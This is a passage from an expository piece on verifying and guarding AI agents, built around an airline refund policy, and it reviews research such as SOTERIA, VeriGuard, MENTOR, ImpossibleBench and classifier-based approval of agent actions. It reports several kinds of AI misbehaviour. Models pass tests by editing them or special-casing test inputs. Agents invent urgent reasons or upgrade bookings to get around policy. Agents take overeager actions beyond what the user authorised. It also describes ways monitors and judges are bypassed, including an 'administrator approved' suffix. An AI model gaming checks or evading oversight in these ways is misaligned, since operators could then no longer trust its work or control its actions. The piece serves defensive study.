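The cancellation plan fails because, on the path where the customer booked within 24 hours, the log contains one call to Cancel and none to No-Flown. The formula requires an earlier call to No-Flown, so Dafny cannot prove it. SOTERIA rejects the plan before any tool has run and tells the model which formula failed. The repaired plan has to call No-Flown and refuse the cancellation if the customer has already flown, because the formula also requires No-Flown to return true.

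The same method can prove that the agent takes a required later step. SOTERIA rejects plans with loops, so a run that never gets stuck must eventually end, provided that the tools respond. If a formula requires the agent to read back every file it writes, Dafny checks at each point where the plan can end that the log contains those later reads.

Large plans are harder to get right, so the planner can reuse smaller ones that the verifier has already checked, such as a standard refund procedure. The proof of the larger plan relies only on the contract of each smaller plan. With GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed within the allowed retries when these smaller plans were available, compared with 38 of 60 without them. If no plan passes in full, SOTERIA uses the one that satisfied the most conditions, so failing some checks does not necessarily stop a plan from running.

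### The plan and the monitor compared

In SOTERIA's normal mode, the model that carries out the plan gets a list of the remaining steps but may call any tool. A monitor called SpecMonitor checks each proposed call by adding it to the log of what has actually happened, and blocks the call if the resulting log would break a contract or a formula. If a call is blocked, the list of remaining steps helps the model find another way forward.

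He and colleagues tested SOTERIA with four models on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs with many tools. They recorded no violations with any model when SOTERIA was in use. Without a safeguard, Claude Opus 4.6 committed 11 violations on the airline tasks alone.

An ablation on the airline tasks, run with two models, shows where the improvement came from by adding or removing one component at a time. "Completed" counts every finished task, including those where the agent broke a rule.

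| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: completed | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 54% | 27 | 58% |
| Verification added | 10 | 56% | 24 | 56% |
| Reusable smaller plans added | 12 | 54% | 22 | 62% |
| Monitor added | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verifying the plan removed only three violations with each model, a difference that could be chance. The monitor removed the rest. A proof about a plan covers only runs that follow the plan, and the model carrying it out can skip a step or call something else. Such departures probably explain most of the 12 violations that GPT-5.4-mini still had after verification, because nearly all of its plans passed once it had the smaller plans to build on. Some violations may come from plans that never passed.

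The airline should therefore give the monitor nearly all the safety credit for rules that a gate can enforce. It could give the verifier more credit if ordinary code carried out the plan, as CaMeL's interpreter does with the programs that CaMeLoT checks. SOTERIA also has a strict mode, which runs only fully verified plans and blocks any call that the plan does not allow at that point. This can block harmless calls. For example, if a customer asks to cancel one booking and see another, strict mode blocks the lookup when it is not in the plan. He and colleagues report no test results for this mode.

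The plan appears to help mainly by making the agent more useful. With SOTERIA, Opus completed 88% of airline tasks and 90% of retail tasks, up from 64% and 54% with no safeguard. In retail, the unaided model often collected all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human instead of making the exchange. The plan specified which change to make and when.

This benefit did not extend to every benchmark. On Toolathlon, Opus completed 19% of tasks with SOTERIA and 30% without any safeguard, although more than half of the tasks it completed without a safeguard involved a violation. Planning also raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from about $0.32 to $0.80, because the system makes a new plan each time the customer replies.

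The ablation did not test the monitor alone, so how much the plan adds to it is unknown. The nearest comparison is with AgentSpec, a runtime monitor without plans. The researchers translated their formulas into AgentSpec's rule format. Over five runs on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning retries, SOTERIA completed 50.8% of tasks without a violation and AgentSpec completed 48.0%, with overlapping margins of error.

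Verifying the plan may also improve safety when a rule requires a later step, because a monitor can only notice at the end that the step is missing. The evidence for this is thin, since only two of the 98 formulas in the three benchmarks require a later step, in both cases reading back a file the agent has written or edited. Neither formula applies to the airline tasks, so the ablation did not test this benefit. An airline that wanted to claim it for refund confirmations would have to run its own test.

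### Who wrote the score sheet

SOTERIA's zero, like LeanGuard's, is true by construction, because He and colleagues scored conformance with the same formulas that SpecMonitor enforces, except for the two about later steps. The score therefore can't be used to detect rules that the formulas omit or misstate.

A model drafted the formulas from the written policies, and the researchers validated them against each policy clause by clause. While auditing the results, they still found wrong and missing formulas, which they corrected. Correcting these errors was sensible, but it means that the final formulas were partly shaped by the tasks on which the researchers report their success. A fair test of the formulas would use new tasks and judges who work from the written policy.

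Even the published list seems to leave gaps. The airline's policy is to pay $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. One formula requires the amount to be $100 or $50 per passenger, and another requires the flight to be cancelled or delayed, but neither connects the amount to the reason. As written, they would let an agent pay $100 per passenger for a delay.

The researchers also criticise an unguarded agent for upgrading a customer to business class so that the booking would qualify for cancellation. No formula on the list appears to forbid this. An agent could satisfy every formula by upgrading the booking, looking it up again and confirming that no flight had been flown.

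### When a tool contract is false

A proof about a plan also depends on the tools doing what their contracts state. Dafny establishes only a conditional claim:

all tool contracts are true ⇒ every run that follows the plan obeys the formulas

If one contract is false, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to the real system. SOTERIA's progress check can catch contracts that contradict each other, because they make Σ impossible to satisfy, but it can't catch a contract that is false but consistent with the others.

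Suppose that under No-Flown's contract, "true" means the customer has flown no part of the booking, but the code checks only the return flight. A customer flies to Lisbon on Friday and asks on Saturday to cancel the whole booking, still within 24 hours of purchase. The verified plan calls No-Flown, receives "true", and cancels. SpecMonitor allows this because its log shows the required check with the required result. The planner, the verifier and the monitor have all worked correctly, but the airline refunds a flight the customer has taken. The plan check and the monitor offer no independent protection here because both rely on the same false contract.

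SpecMonitor compares each result with the tool's postcondition and aborts the run if the result violates it. This catches a cancellation tool that returns a booking still marked as active. It does not catch a wrong answer that satisfies the postcondition, or a change that does not appear in the result. The abort also comes too late if the faulty tool has already sent money.

False descriptions are common among tools that agents use. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code. Outside developers offer these tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. The description did not match the code for 9.93% of the tools, a figure that includes the language model's errors. A small fraction of the servers accounted for most of the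 faulty tools.

In most of the mismatches, the description misstated what the tool does, chiefly by claiming functions that the code lacks. Such a claim will often just make a plan fail, but undeclared side effects are more dangerous for a safety argument. In the paper's example, a weather tool also stores the user's query, updates the user's profile and sends a report to an analytics service. A contract based on the description would omit these effects, so the verifier would treat the tool as if it only looked up the weather.

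SOTERIA's contracts start from such descriptions. A model drafts them from each tool's input and output types and explanatory comments, and people then validate them. The quality of a draft depends on the evidence behind it. *Contract2Tool* (2026) tested how well models infer tools' conditions and effects. Models given only a tool's name wrote contracts that exactly matched the correct one in 43% of cases on average. The study also gave models documentation and records of the tool in use, which included the state before and after each call. An airline can produce such records by running every tool on a copy of its database, including on partly flown bookings.

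## Programs written by a model and accepted by a checker

In SOTERIA, a model carries out the verified plan and can depart from it. Designers can avoid this problem by having the model write an ordinary program in advance. Once a checker has accepted the program, it runs without the model, for every customer, until someone replaces it.

Suppose the airline wants a function that works out how much to refund. Five steps lead from the refund policy to a running function.

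1. People: the airline's staff write a specification. One condition might be that a refund never exceeds the amount paid.
2. Learned: the model writes the function. For some checkers it also writes a proof that the function meets the specification.
3. Programmed: the checker accepts or rejects the result. After a rejection, the model gets the error messages and tries again.
4. Programmed: a compiler translates the accepted function into instructions for the computer.
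5. Programmed: the function runs on the airline's servers with the help of a runtime, the supporting software that manages its memory and does some of its arithmetic.

If the checker rejects every function that the airline would not want, the airline needs no evidence about the model, whether it understood the policy, guessed, or followed a planted instruction. The safety argument depends instead on the specification, the checker, the compiler and the runtime, and a fault in any of them can lead to a wrong refund. Like any gate, the function also needs correct facts from the adapter.

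### Proof-carrying code and the small kernel

Finding a proof can take a very long search, but checking a finished one is mechanical. George Necula and Peter Lee used this difference in 1996 in a method called proof-carrying code. A stranger who wants to run a program inside someone else's operating system sends a proof that the program follows the owner's safety rules, for example that it reads only the memory it is allowed to read. The owner's computer works out from the program itself what the proof has to establish, then checks it. If someone alters the program before it arrives, either the proof no longer fits or the altered program is also safe by the owner's rules. The owner therefore does not have to trust the stranger. An airline can likewise require a proof with each program a language model writes, so that it does not have to trust the model.

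Lean, the language of the LeanGuard gate, applies this idea to proofs in general. Much of its software helps people and models construct proofs, but every proof must pass a small trusted component called the kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel), as *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) traces the idea back half a century to Robin Milner, who designed a programming language in which only a protected core could produce theorems. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, argues that the kernel must reject bad proofs on its own because an attacker can bypass the software around it. Anderson's reference monitor had to be small enough to analyse for much the same reason.

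Even a small kernel can have bugs, and in 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a false proof before its developers fixed the fault. Users can now check a proof with several kernels written by different people. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of these, con-leche, which comes with a proof that everything it accepts holds in a model built from set theory. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. The trusted part now includes the set theory and con-leche's compiler and runtime. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a second language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. A false proof can pass both versions only if something goes wrong in two unrelated compilers or runtimes, or in what the two versions share.

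### A sorted list with nothing in it

A checker can only hold a program to the specification it has. Sha's fast sorting program needed a check after every run, whereas a proof can cover all runs in advance. Suppose the airline asks a model for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output is sorted:

for all positions i < j in the output, output[i] ≤ output[j]

A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets a specification that requires only sorted output, because an empty list has no two elements that could be out of order. The proof is short and valid, so the checker correctly accepts it.

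Requiring the output to be as long as the input doesn't help much, because the function could return a list of zeros. Requiring the same values to appear is still too weak, because the function could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The specification has to count each value v:

for every v, count(v, output) = count(v, input)

Together, the two conditions allow exactly one output for any list of numbers. If the list held bookings to be sorted by date, they could allow more than one, because two bookings with the same date could appear in either order. The conditions do not limit how long the function takes.

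The same thing can happen with refunds. A function that always returns zero meets the condition that no refund exceeds the amount paid. That protects the airline's money but not its customers, so the specification should state the exact amount:

refund = paid, if hours since purchase ≤ 24 or the fare is refundable; otherwise refund = 0

The specification for the airline's policy is now about as long as the program it describes. Checking a program against a specification works well for sorting because two lines describe the correct result of any sorting program, however intricate. If the airline's policy has forty exceptions, its specification will have them too, and a reviewer may find it as hard to read as the code.

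### What tests, types and proofs show

The checker in step 3 can be a set of tests, a type checker or a proof checker. Each would accept different bad sorting functions.

| Acceptor | What acceptance shows | A bad sorting function that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The output was right for the inputs tried | One that stores the answers to the tests |
| Type checker | For every input, any output has the declared type | One that always returns an empty list |
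| Proof checker | For every input, the output meets the specification | Any that the specification fails to exclude |

These differences can be smaller in practice. TACIT's types rule out leaks of secret data as well as malformed values, and Lean treats a theorem as a type and its proof as a value of that type.

Programs that have been proved correct still need tests. A test runs the compiled program on a real machine and compares the result with the answer someone expected, so it can expose a compiler fault or a wrong specification that a proof about the source code would not reveal.

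### Passing the tests without doing the task

Passing a small set of tests can be good evidence that a program works if its programmer was trying to solve the problem, but it is weaker evidence if a model was trying to make the tests pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models pass tests by violating the written task. They altered the tests of two coding benchmarks to contradict the task. In the "one-off" version they changed one expected answer, and in the "conflicting" version they added a test that contradicted an existing one. The instructions told models to follow the written task and to stop if they found a flawed test, so any model that passed had cheated.

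GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones based on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects. It passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, a set of short, self-contained problems. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that checked for the test inputs, counted how often the test had called it, or returned an object that compares as equal to anything. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all of these methods.

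Some of the countermeasures rely on the model's cooperation:

- A strict prompt cut GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, it only brought GPT-5 down from 66% to 54%.
- Letting the model hand a flawed task to a person lowered GPT-5's rate on those SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

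Hiding the tests works whatever the model intends. It brought cheating close to zero, but the models solved fewer of the original tasks without the tests to guide them. Making the tests read-only reduced performance less, but it prevented only one kind of cheating, which was editing the tests.

These models date from 2025, and the rates apply to tasks that could be passed only by cheating, so they do not measure how often a pass on an ordinary task is false. They still show that an airline should not count tests as evidence if the coding agent could see or change them while working. If an agent rewrites the refund gate, the airline can run a separate set of hidden tests on a machine the agent cannot reach.

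Proofs need the same protection, because a model could replace a hard theorem with an easy one. Comparator, a tool listed in Lean's package index, Reservoir, checks a submitted proof against a fixed statement the user supplies. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked, but *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a bet that models will do so.

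### How well models write verified programs

Benchmarks that test whether models can write programs and prove them correct differ in what they give the model. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), the model receives a formal specification and must write a program and its proof. In *VERINA* (2025) and *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the model must also write the specification from a description in ordinary language.

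The vericoding study included 157 tasks adapted from VERINA. In Dafny, which SOTERIA also uses, GPT-5 solved 76.4% of them, and 87.3% were solved by at least one of the nine models. In Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, the figures were 30.7% and 46.8%. Success therefore depended heavily on the language and checker. These figures are from 2025, so they probably understate what current models can do.

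In the original CLEVER study, the best methods solved one of the 161 problems from start to finish. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three coding agents on the same problems, with newer models, better tools and more time. Claude Opus 4.6 solved up to 59 by CLEVER's own standard. The researchers also found that 80 of the 161 human-written reference specifications were arguably wrong. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

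Leaving out the faulty entries changes the picture:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and prove a program for a sound reference specification | 89.7% | 92.3% | 67.9% |
| Write a valid specification, then a program proved to meet it | 96.2% | 90.4% | 75.2% |

The second row is less certain, because the agents judged whether their own specifications were valid. The researchers inspected only Claude's work systematically. Even so, these models can usually prove short programs correct, and the specification has become the weaker part of the argument.

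Some faulty specifications are easy to notice because no program can satisfy them. In 15 problems, the specification used "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". The airline would make this mistake if it wrote "the fare is refundable and the refund equals the amount paid" instead of "if the fare is refundable, the refund equals the amount paid". No function could meet the first version for a non-refundable ticket, so the proof would fail and somebody would investigate.

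A specification that is too weak gives no such warning. Claude proved programs correct for 34 of the faulty entries, GPT-5.4 for 33 and Kimi for 24. The models succeeded more often when the error made the specification weaker. Trying to prove a program exposed only about half of the faulty references, while comparing the references with newly written specifications exposed most.

That comparison has a loophole. CLEVER accepts a model's specification Q as equivalent to the reference P if the model can prove

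for every program f: (P holds for f on every input) ⇔ (Q holds for f on every input)

If specifications P and Q are both impossible to satisfy, then P(f) and Q(f) are false for every program f, so the two specifications are equivalent even if they describe different tasks. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring an example program for each specification, which would show that it can be satisfied.

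Another 13 descriptions allowed more than one reasonable reading, most often at the edge of the permitted inputs. "Within 24 hours of purchase," for example, may or may not include a request made exactly 24 hours later. The airline could ask two people to write the specification separately, then have a model try to prove the two versions equivalent. Any failure would point to a mistake or a question the airline has to settle. The airline should also test both versions on past refunds whose correct amounts its staff know.

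### What people must read in a 43-million-line proof

In October 2026, Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and translating it exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments. Lean's kernel checks every step, so nobody has to read the code to know that the conclusion follows.

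People still have to check what was proved. According to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the definitions that give the theorem its meaning take up about 5,600 lines, including those for the 26 "sporadic" groups that fit none of the infinite families on the list. The post describes the existence of the proof as the best evidence that the statement is right, and its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

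The proof is good evidence against a definition that describes the wrong group, because the real group would then be missing from the list and the theorem would be false and have no proof. It is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, because a longer list of groups makes the theorem easier to prove. The empty list likewise passed as sorted because the specification excluded too little.

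The checked code can also omit the main statement. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who knows only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily be misled. One paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, while its code proves only a corollary from the paper. An airline could make the same mistake by presenting a proof that refunds are never negative as a proof that its refund function is correct.

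Reviewers must also check a proof's axioms, the statements it assumes without proof. Ordinary Lean proofs rely on at most three standard axioms. A model that cannot prove a difficult step could declare it as a new axiom, and the kernel would accept proofs that rely on it. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and Comparator rejects any proof that uses an axiom outside a permitted list.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied these checks to the 26 Lean files behind the website's own mathematical pages. Six kernels accepted all 26, yet 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files prove. With a newer version of Lean, two files no longer compiled and eight theorems relied on a standard axiom that the pages had not listed. The kernels could not detect the overstated claims because they do not check the web pages. A safety argument in ordinary language can also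 claim more than was proved, so somebody has to compare each of its claims with the formal statement.

These reviewers have an easier job than the airline in one respect, because the work is done once the kernel accepts a theorem and people have checked its meaning. The airline still has to compile its refund function and run it on a server with facts from a database.

### VeriGuard's proved guards

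A model can also write the gate itself. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, start with a safety request in ordinary language, such as a ban on emailing addresses outside the company. A model turns the request into a Python function, called the policy, and a set of formal constraints. It asks the user about anything ambiguous, or chooses the most plausible reading if no user is available. The system then tests the policy and passes it to Nagini, a program verifier, which tries to prove

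{C_pre} p {C_post}

The proof must show that if the conditions C_pre hold before the policy p runs, the conditions C_post hold when it finishes. If a test or the proof fails, the model revises its work. Once accepted, the policy checks each action the agent proposes.

Agent Security Bench includes attacks that use planted instructions and corrupted memories. Without a defence, about 50% to 64% of attacks succeeded on average, depending on the model, and none succeeded with VeriGuard.

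No attack succeeded against VeriGuard, but none succeeded against a simpler defence either, so we can't attribute that result to the proof. In the simpler defence, a model judged each action directly, with no policy code and no proof. VeriGuard did interfere less with the agent's work. With Claude Sonnet 4, for example, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks under VeriGuard and 68.3% under the simpler defence.

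An ablation with Gemini 2.5 Flash supports the same conclusion. Adding the first draft of the policy cut the average attack success rate from 53.5% to about 10%, and later rounds of clarification and testing brought it to zero. These steps came before formal verification, so the proof had no successful attacks left to prevent on the benchmark. A proof may still matter for cases outside the benchmark, but an airline would have to argue that separately.

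The attack success rate also depended on how the scaffold responded to a violation. When it only warned the agent and asked for a new plan, 11.9% of attacks succeeded, because the agent could ignore the warning. No attacks succeeded when the scaffold also blocked the offending tool call, so a proved policy can prevent violations only if the scaffold enforces its decisions.

On Mind2Web-SC, a test of whether users may perform certain actions on websites, VeriGuard missed at most 1% of forbidden actions, and 5% to 9% of its refusals were mistaken.

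Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is only as good as the constraints, which a model also writes, and that the user has to validate them. If the model takes "within 24 hours of purchase" to mean within 24 hours of departure, it may put the same mistake into both the policy code and the constraints, and Nagini will then prove that they agree. The airline should write the constraints itself, or have someone check them against the policy document without looking at the code.

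Even with correct constraints, VeriGuard depends on a model at runtime. As in ActGov, a model supplies the values that the proved function checks. In VeriGuard, the model extracts these values from the agent's text, so if it misreads the card number, the function can still approve a payment to an attacker.

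## Learned steps inside the programmed check

Designers often call a gate like VeriGuard's deterministic, since its last step is ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same rules and facts. But a model may have produced the rules or the facts. The airline's gate could depend on a model at three points:

- **Writing the rules.** A model translates the refund policy into the specification that the gate enforces.
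- **Supplying the facts.** A model reads a customer's message and records, for example, that the customer missed the flight because of a death in the family.
- **Judging meaning.** A model decides whether an email contains personal data, which no database field records.

People can review the rules before the gate goes live, but the facts and judgements arise during each conversation. A safety argument that depends on them therefore needs measured error rates for the models involved.

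### How MENTOR turns a manual into rules

Researchers call the translation of ordinary language into formal rules autoformalization. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, use it to build a gate from a company's written manual. In their example, an agent books business trips. The manual requires it to check the distance before any booking, forbids flights on routes shorter than 500 km, and allows business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is left. MENTOR expresses the rule about checking the distance as

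¬(train(x, y) ∨ flight(x, y)) W distance_checked(x, y)

W stands for "weak until". The agent is not allowed to book a train or a flight from x to y until it has checked the distance between them, and if it never checks, it is never allowed to book. It has to check each route separately.

Three model roles produce these rules. In the experiments, Claude Opus 5 ran the whole loop:

1. Learned: the translator reads the manual and the list of tools, and writes the rules.
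2. Learned: the evaluator reads the manual, invents example runs of the agent, and labels each one as compliant or not.
3. Programmed: a conflict checker applies the rules to the examples and lists every case where the result differs from the label.
4. Learned: the translator corrects the rules, or disputes a label by pointing to the manual. The evaluator reviews the dispute.
5. Learned: the orchestrator coordinates the revisions and settles any remaining disagreements. The loop ends when the rules match all the examples or after a fixed number of rounds.

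The conflict checker is deterministic, but it compares two readings of the manual that came from the same model. It cannot detect a mistake that both readings share, just as VeriGuard cannot detect one shared by its code and constraints. The checker also misses a faulty rule if no example involves it. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement "does not prove that it captures every requirement correctly".

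The quality of the rules depends heavily on the model that writes them. In one test, an agent running on the small model Qwen3 attempted each of a set of office tasks three times. It succeeded all three times on 64% of the tasks when Opus 5 had written the rules, and on 34% when Claude Sonnet had.

Once the rules exist, ordinary code works out which calls would break a rule, either immediately or by making a later violation unavoidable, and which would bring the agent closer to finishing. MENTOR can therefore suggest a permitted call when it blocks one. It can also prevent the agent from ending the task before making a required booking, which Ray's gate for endless runs cannot do. In the main tests, however, MENTOR let the agent stop after 25 calls even if the booking was still missing.

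### Turning free text into facts

MENTOR's code cannot read the user's request, so a second model, the labeller, turns it into a record. For a trip from Toronto to Chicago, the record might contain the two cities, "business" as the class and "false" for urgency. When a tool returns free text, the labeller chooses one label or none from a short list, with labels such as "500 km or more".

Without a gate, agents often invented an urgent business reason after the booking tool had refused business class. MENTOR blocks this by requiring the urgency field to come from the user's request. But if the labeller wrongly records the trip as urgent and economy is full, the gate will allow business class even though its code works correctly.

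Anand and colleagues tested the whole system on MANTRA, their own benchmark of tasks with written manuals. They adapted two parts of the benchmark from τ²-bench. The table gives the share of tasks on which the agent succeeded in all five attempts.

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini, no gate | GPT-5.4 mini, MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5, no gate | Claude Haiku 4.5, MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
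| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

Some of Haiku's smaller gains could be due to chance, but the improvement is consistent. Llama 3.1, a small model, went from 0% to 76% on banking tasks from another group's benchmark.

These gains depended on a good labeller. With GPT-4.1 as the labeller, Qwen3 succeeded in all three attempts on 80% of the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks. With any of five weaker, untuned models as the labeller, it did so on 2% to 7%. Without a gate, it had succeeded in all five attempts on 33%. When the labeller supplied wrong facts, a gate with the right rules was therefore much worse than no gate. In retail, the choice of labeller made little difference, so operators need to measure the effect on their own tasks.

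The airline would need to know the miss rate, which is how often the labeller's mistakes let a forbidden call through. None of these figures measures that. A task can fail because the agent broke a rule or because it never finished, and the score does not distinguish the two. Anand and colleagues also exclude agents that converse with people, because MENTOR, like LeanGuard, does not check what the agent says.

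### How accurately models translate a policy

Better figures on misses come from a product that checks a chatbot's answers. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe Automated Reasoning checks, a service from Amazon Web Services. Models first translate a policy document into a set of logical rules, M. When the chatbot answers a question, models translate the answer into premises P and a conclusion C. A solver then approves the answer only if

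M ∧ P ⊨ C

which means that the conclusion is true in every case where the rules and the premises hold. In its strictest setting, the service has three models translate each answer and asks the solver whether the translations agree. It approves nothing unless all three do.

The researchers tested the service on 563 answers about public documents, three times each, using rules that nobody had reviewed. They also tested three models that judged the answers directly, without logic.

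| Method | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, one translation | 27 (4.8%) | 317 (28.0%) |
| Logic, three translations that agree | 10 (1.8%) | 169 (14.9%) |
| Three model judges that agree | 30 (5.4%) | 366 (32.4%) |

With a single translation, the solver did about as well as the plain judges, missing slightly fewer wrong answers and approving slightly fewer correct ones. An exact solver gives little advantage if the translation it receives is unreliable. Requiring three translations to agree cut the miss rate to 1.8% but raised the false-block rate to 85.1%.

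An and colleagues summarise the strict setting as 99.4% sound. They count wrong approvals as a share of all decisions, so a service that approved nothing would score 100%. Of the 179 answers that the strict setting approved, 5.6% were wrong. That 5.6% is the relevant figure for an airline that wants to tell customers they can trust an approved answer. The researchers made the wrong answers by mechanically altering correct ones, so a chatbot's real mistakes may be harder or easier to catch.

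The logic did work better than plain model judges when a model could keep revising its answer. In a test on 14 questions that the source documents could not answer, a model could rewrite rejected answers up to ten times. The three model judges eventually approved answers to nine of the questions, while the logic-based service approved an answer to one.

Other researchers look for translation errors by translating more than once. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, turn a formal rule back into ordinary language, formalize it again, and have a solver compare the two versions. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) treats non-equivalent translations of a sentence as a sign that the sentence is ambiguous. Both methods catch translations that vary but miss a mistake the model makes every time.

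*Position* (2026), a paper on combining neural networks with exact solvers, argues that a model can translate statements into a proof checker's formal language without weakening the guarantee, because the checker still makes the decision. But the guarantee covers only the translated statement, and since nobody reads the translation of every customer's message, translation errors can go unnoticed.

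### Setting the threshold for a judge

Some designs skip the translation and use a model to judge each call. Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with DynaGuard, a model trained for this purpose. On one airline task, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups, because it applied a rule about confirming certain actions to all actions. On another task, it blocked a call justified by an invented urgent reason in ten runs and allowed it in two.

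Many judges produce a score, and the operator chooses the score at which the gate starts blocking. Suppose a judge scores each outgoing email from 0 to 100 on how likely it is to contain personal data. The airline's staff have labelled 39 past emails that contain such data and 100 that do not. The counts below are invented.

| Block at or above | Emails missed (of 39) | Harmless emails blocked (of 100) | Bound on the miss rate |
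|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 7 | 4 | 8/40 = 20% |
| 60 | 3 | 15 | 4/40 = 10% |
| 40 | 1 | 38 | 2/40 = 5% |
| 20 | 0 | 70 | 1/40 = 2.5% |

Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false blocks. Conformal calibration is a method for choosing a threshold that keeps the expected miss rate below a target. If the judge misses k of n labelled violations, the bound is

(k + 1) / (n + 1)

The added 1s account for the next email, which nobody has labelled. If it resembles the 39 examples, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 40 scores. With the threshold set at a score of 40, only one example scores too low to be blocked, so the new email can avoid being blocked only if it ranks among the two lowest, which has a 2 in 40 chance.

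For a 5% target, the airline would set the threshold at 40, which would block 38% of harmless emails. With this data, it could meet a 1% target only by blocking every email, because the bound is 2.5% even with no misses. It would need at least 99 labelled violations to avoid that. The guarantee is also an average over many possible sets of examples, so one particular threshold may perform worse.

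Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary requests and 35 were attackers' goals. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a judge scores a random violation above a random acceptable item, ranged from .660 to .858. Guessing would give .5 and a perfect judge would score 1. The judges saw only the instructions, without a tool call or a conversation, so they had less information than a deployed gate would.

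When Ray calibrated the judges to a 5% miss target, every judge had to block everything because there were too few violations to calibrate on. Ray used half of the violations at a time, which is 17 or 18, and by the arithmetic above even 18 gives 1/19, which is more than 5%. A perfect judge would also have had to block everything. Looser targets are a better test of the judges. At a 10% target, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of acceptable items. At a 20% target it missed about 14%, but there were too few examples to confirm that its true miss rate was below 20%.

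Calibration also assumes that future violations resemble the labelled ones, but an attacker can craft violations that don't. Ray added 16 tokens to each item, suggesting that an administrator had already approved it. With the threshold fixed, the miss rate clearly rose for 8 of the 11 judges tested, by 20 to 60 percentage points. An operator can calibrate to a stricter target to allow for such attacks. For instance, if added text could raise the miss rate by at most 3 points, a judge calibrated to 2% would still meet a 5% target. But no stricter calibration could meet that target if the rise were 20 points, and testing particular attacks cannot rule out a worse one.

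Judges also varied in how well they used the source of an instruction. Ray showed them pairs with the same action and instruction, differing only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A 7-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised (tool-output) version as riskier 96.7% of the time and a 3-billion-parameter model did so 56.1% of the time, while a half-billion-parameter model did no better than guessing. CaMeL's interpreter records the source in a label, so an airline that needs this distinction can get it from code.

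### Classifiers that approve commands

Coding agents now use judges on a large scale to replace the permission prompts that users tend to click through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for one of these judges. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit the project without a check, but sends riskier actions, including most shell commands, to a classifier. A fast first stage outputs yes or no and leans towards blocking. A second stage reasons at length about whatever the first flags.

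The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to approve something, and the tools' output, which might contain planted instructions.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

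An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised, usually in an attempt to be helpful. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but treated something the user said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code changes does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

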